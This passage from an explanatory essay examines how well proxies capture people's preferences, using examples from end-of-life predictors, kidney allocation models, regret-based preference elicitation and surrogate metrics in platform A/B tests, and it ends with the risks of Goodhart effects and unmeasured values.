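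*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised predictor is unnecessary when the patient left good evidence of their wishes, because people can use that evidence without a model, and unhelpful when the patient left none, because the model has nothing personal to learn from and may mislead. Many cases fall between these two, with the evidence scattered across thousands of messages that no doctor has time to read. In those cases, a search tool that found the relevant messages might provide much of the benefit without making a prediction.

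Also, nobody can check these predictions in the cases that matter. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, the patient can't tell them they were wrong. A patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Researchers therefore have to test predictors on healthy people's answers about hypothetical situations, and those answers can change too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably.

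### When one error is worse than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the two ways of being wrong about resuscitation have different consequences. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient wants it. Write $c_1$ for the loss from withholding it from someone who wants it, and $c_2$ for the loss from giving it to someone who doesn't. Attempting resuscitation has the lower expected loss when

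$$(1-p)\,c_2 < p\,c_1, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c_2}{c_1 + c_2}.$$

If wrongly withholding resuscitation is nine times as bad as wrongly attempting it, staff should attempt it whenever the probability $p$ that the patient would want it is above 10%. Suppose a predictor puts $p$ at 30% for one patient. Predicting that the patient would refuse has a 70% chance of being right, which is about as accurate as the best predictors in these tests. But withholding resuscitation has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 9 = 2.7$, compared with $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$ for attempting it.

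A model can wrongly predict that a patient would refuse resuscitation, or that a patient would want it. The usual reason for giving more weight to the first error is that death is permanent, while doctors can later withdraw treatment from someone they revived. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) argues on these grounds that a fairness measure is inadequate if it treats the two errors alike.

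However, a ratio of nine to one would not suit everyone. According to Shalowitz and colleagues, most Americans consider a permanent coma as bad as death or worse. For someone with this view, months of unwanted treatment could be the greater harm, and those months can't be given back either. The hospital therefore also has to guess how much worse the patient would consider one error than the other.

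These errors may also fall mainly on particular groups. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A patient who doesn't want resuscitation in every circumstance might still refuse to sign an order because she fears that staff would neglect her. A model trained on signed orders would treat her distrust as a preference, much as the hospital's tool treated poor access to care as good health. Leaving ethnicity out of the model would not solve the problem, because it might then apply the majority's wishes to people who don't share them.

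### Who should get a kidney

There are too few donated kidneys for everyone who needs one, and researchers have proposed asking the public or other affected people how to set priorities. When a model is built from their answers, the people whose preferences it represents are usually not the people who bear its errors.

The usual way to model someone's preferences about kidney allocation is to show them pairs of patients, ask which should get the kidney, and fit weights to the answers. Many such models use the noisy rule from inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose Maria is choosing between patients who are otherwise identical. She favours one with young children over one without in 73% of cases, and one who is ten years younger in 62%. With $\beta = 1$, having young children is worth $\ln(.73/.27) \approx 1.0$ and being ten years younger is worth $\ln(.62/.38) \approx 0.5$. The model would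 therefore choose a 45-year-old with young children over a childless 30-year-old, because having young children is worth 1.0 and being 15 years younger is worth only 0.75.

If Maria answers the same questions a week later and favours the parent in only 62% of cases, having children is now worth 0.5, and the younger patient gets the kidney. Such changes are common. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that people who answered the same kidney questions in ten sessions changed their answers on controversial cases about 10–18% of the time. Models trained on different sessions also made significantly different predictions.

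*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes questioning people repeatedly over time, so that the weights reflect their lasting views. This should reduce random error, but it can't settle which attributes ought to count. Some people think that a criminal record or drug use should affect who gets a kidney, and others strongly disagree. If a designer averages their answers, a criminal record gets a smaller weight but still lowers someone's chance of a transplant, and the second group may think it should have no weight at all.

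Interviews suggest that a weighted sum also leaves out much of how people decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), members of the public explained their judgments about kidney patients. They used various rules of thumb to simplify the decision, sometimes changed their minds, and sometimes lacked confidence because they wanted more information. A model fitted to their final choices would give equal weight to a confident answer and a reluctant guess.

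A model can at least represent disagreement between people. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) studies programmes in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Its algorithm learns how preferences vary among the people surveyed and draws from that range when it matches patients, instead of using one set of weights for everyone. Suppose a kidney could go to either a parent or a younger patient, and 60% of people would choose the parent. A single set of weights could send every such kidney to the parent, while drawing from the range would send about 40% to younger patients. In simulations, this algorithm satisfied the survey participants' preferences better than earlier ones did.

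Drawing at random also changes who bears the errors. With fixed weights, a small mistake can put the same kind of patient last every time. Maria may be almost indifferent between the two patients, so a wrong choice matters very little by her own values, but the patient who doesn't get the kidney may die waiting for another.

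## How can one test whether a proxy is good enough for a decision?

A proxy can do well on average and still be wrong for a particular choice, so designers need to test it against the decision it will be used for. They can calculate the possible losses from a list of the options, ask the person a few questions, or compare early signals with later outcomes. They can also have the system refer doubtful cases back to the person.

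### Calculating the loss under each plausible set of weights

McClelland studied idealised trade-off curves, but he also gave a procedure that works for any real list of options.

1. List the nondominated options.
2. Choose sets of weights that cover what the person might plausibly want.
3. Find the best option under each of these sets.
4. Choose the sets of weights to test as proxies, including all the sets from step 2.
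5. Find the option that each proxy would select.
6. Work out what that option is worth under each plausible set of true weights, and compare it with the best option.

Suppose Anna is choosing between three flats.

| Flat | Commute | Monthly rent | Commute score | Rent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 10 minutes | £1,500 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 26 minutes | £1,150 | .6 | .7 |
| Far | 50 minutes | £1,000 | 0 | 1 |

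The scores run from 0 for the worst of the three flats to 1 for the best, and no flat dominates another. We assume the commute deserves a weight $w$ between .2 and .8, and rent gets the remaining $1 - w$. The next table shows how much value Anna would lose under three proxies.

| Proxy | Flat selected | Loss if $w = .2$ | Loss if $w = .4$ | Loss if $w = .6$ | Loss if $w = .8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
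| Rent only | Far | 0 | .06 | .24 | .60 |
| Equal weights | Middle | .12 | 0 | 0 | .18 |
| Commute only | Near | .60 | .26 | .04 | 0 |

If Anna can tolerate a loss of .10, equal weights are good enough as long as $w$ is between .22 and .73. The designer only needs to know whether her weight is in that range, not its exact value.

The check assumes that value is a weighted sum and that the scores are right. Anna, for example, may not mind her first 25 minutes on a train, when she reads, but hate every minute after that. A loss of .10 is also worth £100 a month in rent to someone with $w = .5$ but £250 to someone with $w = .8$, so it is safer to set the tolerance in pounds or minutes and convert it.

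### Asking questions until the worst case is tolerable

In articles such as *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (2006), the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed a method that uses the same losses to decide whether to ask the person more questions.

Let $C$ be the set of all value functions that fit the person's answers so far. The maximum regret of option $a$, as *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines it, is

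$$\mathrm{MR}(a) = \max_{u \in C}\left[\max_b u(b) - u(a)\right].$$

The maximum regret of an option $a$ is the largest selection loss that choosing $a$ could cause. The program picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is within the tolerance, it recommends the option and stops. Otherwise it asks a question, removes from $C$ whatever contradicts the answer, and recalculates.

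The program starts with a range of .2 to .8 for Anna's $w$. Its first question is whether she would rather cut her commute from 50 minutes to 10 or her rent from £1,500 to £1,000. She chooses the commute, so $w$ is above .5. The second question is whether she would pay an extra £400 a month to save 16 minutes. She wouldn't, so $w$ is below .67.

| Answers so far | Possible $w$ | Near | Middle | Far |
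|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .20 to .80 | .60 | **.18** | .60 |
| Prefers the shorter commute | .50 to .80 | **.15** | .18 | .60 |
| Wouldn't pay £400 for 16 minutes | .50 to .67 | .15 | **.03** | .33 |

The bold figures mark the flat the program would choose at each stage. Its choice moves from the middle flat to the near one and back. After two answers, Anna's weight could still be anywhere between a half and two thirds, but even in the worst case, knowing it exactly would gain her at most .03. That is well within her tolerance, so the program recommends the middle flat.

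*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports the same pattern in harder problems, where a program must plan a sequence of actions. Questions aimed at the current recommendation removed nearly all the regret while leaving a lot of uncertainty about the person's values. Questions that halved the widest remaining range of uncertainty reduced regret more slowly. Minimising regret also led to much smaller real losses than the more cautious rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case value.

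This method does not use probabilities, which *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes as decision-making under strict uncertainty. A weight that almost nobody has can therefore affect the choice as much as a common one. Calculating the regret directly is often infeasible when there are many options.

A bigger problem is that the program treats every answer as correct. If Anna turns down the £400 trade but would actually hate the longer commute, so that $w$ is .8, she loses .18 by taking the middle flat instead of the stated .03. People don't always give the same answer twice, as the kidney surveys showed, so a designer should probably repeat any question that decides the result.

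### Predicting later outcomes from early signals

A film service can check how earlier changes to its ranking turned out, even though it can't question every subscriber about every change. But companies care about longer periods than their experiments cover, so they have to extrapolate. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

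Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose a way to do this by combining several short-term measures.

1. Take past records that contain both the early measures and the later outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measures.
2. Run a short experiment and use the model to predict the later outcome of each person in it.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group. The difference estimates the long-term effect.

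For example, suppose subscribers who save a film in their first week watch something on 40 of the next 90 days, while the others watch on 20. If a new layout raises the share who save a film from 30% to 35%, the predicted effect is .05 × (40 − 20) = 1 extra day of viewing per subscriber.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this estimate. Assignment to the experiment's groups must be random, or as good as random. The change must affect the later outcome only through the early measures. The early measures must predict that outcome in the experiment just as they did in the past records.

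Athey and colleagues applied the index to a job-training programme in California. They could have used the first six quarters of data to estimate its effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data. The index is more precise because it ignores changes in employment unrelated to the early measures. But the standard errors don't account for wrong assumptions, so a precise estimate can still be badly biased.

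An index can also lead to better choices than the raw early measures. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue, while targeting rules tuned to early revenue alone did not detectably beat the existing policy.

The largest published check comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on this prediction, 79% showed a significant benefit after 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes that showed a significant benefit, and none that proved significantly harmful.

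The researchers also report that the index and the 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant either way. An index that never detected anything would have agreed with all of those. (The 95% also looks slightly too high. About 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, and this difference alone implies that at least 7.5% of the conclusions disagreed.)

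Missing 35% of the improvements may be acceptable if Netflix can run enough extra tests. It would need about $1/.65 \approx 1.5$ times as many to find the same number of improvements, and two-week tests would let it run up to four times as many.

A two-month test can still be too short. Facebook once removed some quality terms, including the one for clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

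Sigerson and colleagues describe both cases, though the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare and named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, along with pricing and games that push hard for revenue. Their view is therefore less reassuring for engagement ranking, because critics object mainly to its effect on quality. The evidence that reversals are rare is also one-sided, because companies usually stop tests that are going very badly and so have few long-term results for bad changes.

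### Why a signal that predicts an outcome may not raise it

In the example of the new layout, people who save films may watch more because they have more free time. The layout doesn't give anyone free time, so the extra saves could bring no extra viewing. If the layout got people to save films by making the play button harder to find, viewing could fall. The correlation between saving and viewing across subscribers would be the same in every case, because it only compares different people and doesn't show what happens when a company changes how much the same people save.

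Collecting more data on the same people doesn't reliably remove the bias in estimates made from ordinary records. The music service Pandora varied how many adverts listeners heard in a 21-month experiment, and researchers compared the results with such estimates. Sigerson and colleagues report that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs that an occasional user of Pinterest, where people collect images, would become a regular one. They studied people who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, about 4% of whom were active at least three days a week for the next two. Clicking on images and browsing lightly across many topics seemed to predict this change. But when the researchers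 adjusted for how much each person saw, these behaviors became signs that the person would not become a regular user. Saving images and exploring topics in depth predicted regular use with or without the adjustment.

The adjustment still doesn't prove that more saving would bring people back, so Pinterest ran randomised tests. In one test, a ranking that rewarded posts leading to later downloads and screenshots raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. In another, the ranking penalised posts that people opened and left within a second. The overall figures improved, but less active users engaged less and returned less often. Pinterest fixed this with a half-second cutoff for those users. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a way to search for groups in which a proxy fails, since an average can hide them.

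Zhang, Dong and colleagues at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, compared prediction with causation more directly in *DCEO* (2026). They trained one ranking score to predict how much people would spend over four days, and another so that raising the score would increase spending as much as possible. They used a model to estimate that a 5% increase in the predictive score would raise spending by 2.2%, while the same increase in the causal score would raise it by 5.3%.

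These estimates come from past records and could be wrong if something unrecorded affected both the score and spending. In a 41-day randomised test, the causal score increased sales by 0.36% compared with the site's usual proxy. This result supports using the causal score but doesn't confirm the 5.3% figure.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company with enough past experiments can learn which early effects tend to accompany which later ones. Because each experiment assigned people at random, differences in free time between groups should mostly cancel out. But chance can put slightly keener viewers in one group, and that group will save more films and watch more later, even if the change did nothing. Across many small experiments, this pattern can look like strong evidence that saving leads to viewing.

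Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, deal with this in three steps.

1. Collect the estimated effects on each early measure and on the long-term outcome from past experiments.
2. Use the known amount of sampling noise in each experiment to estimate how the true effects vary together.
3. Choose the mix of early measures that best tracks the true long-term effect in an experiment of the planned size.

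For a single early measure, they define its quality as

$$\text{quality} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the true effects on the measure and the true effects on the outcome. The signal is how much the true effects on the measure vary between experiments, and the noise is the variance that comes from sampling people.

Suppose a film service can use either days active or films saved.

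| Early measure | $r$ | Noise/signal | Quality | Quality with ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days active | .9 | 8 | .30 | .67 |
| Films saved | .5 | .56 | .40 | .49 |

Films saved is the better proxy in the small experiment because it responds more clearly, even though it is less closely related to the outcome. Days active is better in the large experiment. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment as well as on what people value.

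The researchers tested this on 307 experiments with a large recommender, setting some aside to check the results. Their mix of three measures had a quality of .30, compared with .26 for the best single measure. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, a quality of .30 means that the proxy and the true long-term effect point in the same direction about 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. The proxy should be right more often when results are clear, and companies usually act only on clear results.

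Netflix has also judged proxies by the decisions they would have led to, much as one uses selection loss to judge a proxy by the option it picks. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to estimate how much its main long-term measure would have risen under several launch rules. The results favoured a new proxy, which Netflix adopted.

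All of this assumes that the next experiment resembles past ones. A proxy learned from tests of notifications may be misleading for tests of ranking. A proxy also tends to become less reliable once a company tries to raise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

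### Returning doubtful cases to the person

A system can also recommend an option only when its lead is safe, and otherwise show the person the leading options. Suppose the score of each option $a$ is off by at most $e_a$. If the proxy selects $\hat a$, then for any rival $b$,

$$U(b) - U(\hat a) \;\le\; e_b + e_{\hat a} - [V(\hat a) - V(b)].$$

As in the three-film example, the lead in the scores offsets part of the errors. The system should abstain if the right-hand side exceeds the tolerance for even one rival.

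Before Anna answers any questions, equal weights give the middle flat a score of .65 and the others .50, a lead of .15. If $w$ is between .2 and .8, the scores of the near and far flats can be off by .30 and the middle flat's by .03. The near or far flat could therefore be better than the middle one by as much as .30 + .03 − .15 = .18. This exceeds her tolerance of .10, so the system should let her choose.

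If two films have almost the same score and the errors are small, the films are about equally good. The system can then choose one itself, since asking the viewer to decide would waste her time. A wide lead can still be unreliable, because the error limits come from past cases and may not hold for a different kind of case. A service that has tested its scores only on ordinary flats doesn't know how far off they are for a houseboat. Companies have a similar problem when a change they are testing has an unusually large early effect. They rarely keep such tests running, so they have little basis for predicting what happens later.

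Abstaining can leave many cases undecided. In the earlier example, where a relative and a model each predict a patient's wishes, the two disagree in 42% of cases, and someone still has to decide those.

Abstention also helps only if people choose better than the system, and they may not. At the hospital that used cost as a proxy for need, doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected only about a tenth of the bias. Most participants in the experiment that re-ranked political posts on X noticed no effect on their experience.

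OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the April 2025 update, but the company released it anyway, so reviewers also need the power to stop a decision. None of these cases involved a system that referred only its doubtful decisions to people. Reviewers might pay more attention if they knew why a decision had been referred to them.

It probably helps if the people using a score can see how the system calculated it. The workshop participants preferred simple indices to elaborate ones, partly because managers lose trust in an index when nobody can explain why it changed. They also thought that managers who know a test differs from earlier ones should adjust the estimate. These are the opinions of experienced people, but the workshop did not measure how often such adjustments improve decisions.

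### A value that nobody measured

Suppose the middle flat is above a bar, and the noise would reduce its value to Anna by .30. If her weight on the commute is .6, the middle flat is worth .34 to her instead of .64, and the near flat is worth .60. She loses .26 by taking the middle flat, nearly eight times the worst-case loss that the program calculated after her two answers.

McClelland's check can't detect this loss, because noise isn't one of the attributes. Anna answered both questions honestly, but they covered only commuting and rent. Abstention doesn't help either, because the middle flat seems safe to recommend after her answers.

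Checking later outcomes would help only if the service chose an outcome that noise affects. If it checked whether tenants were still in their flats after six months, it would count Anna as a success, because she had signed a one-year lease. Recommenders that treat returning users as satisfied can make the same mistake. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative.

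Better statistics can't correct a poor choice of outcome. When the Taobao researchers changed the goal from four-day spending to four-day clicks, their system put 99.9% of the weight on predicted clicks. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model on survey answers about individual posts and whether people intended to return. Using the model improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test at Meta, although people can intend to return to a feed they would be better off without.

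Open questions let people mention what the designer left out. The flat service could ask Anna whether anything would make her turn the flat down, and suggest that she visit it on a Friday night. It could also ask people why they rejected its top recommendation. If several mentioned noise, the designer would know to add it as an attribute.
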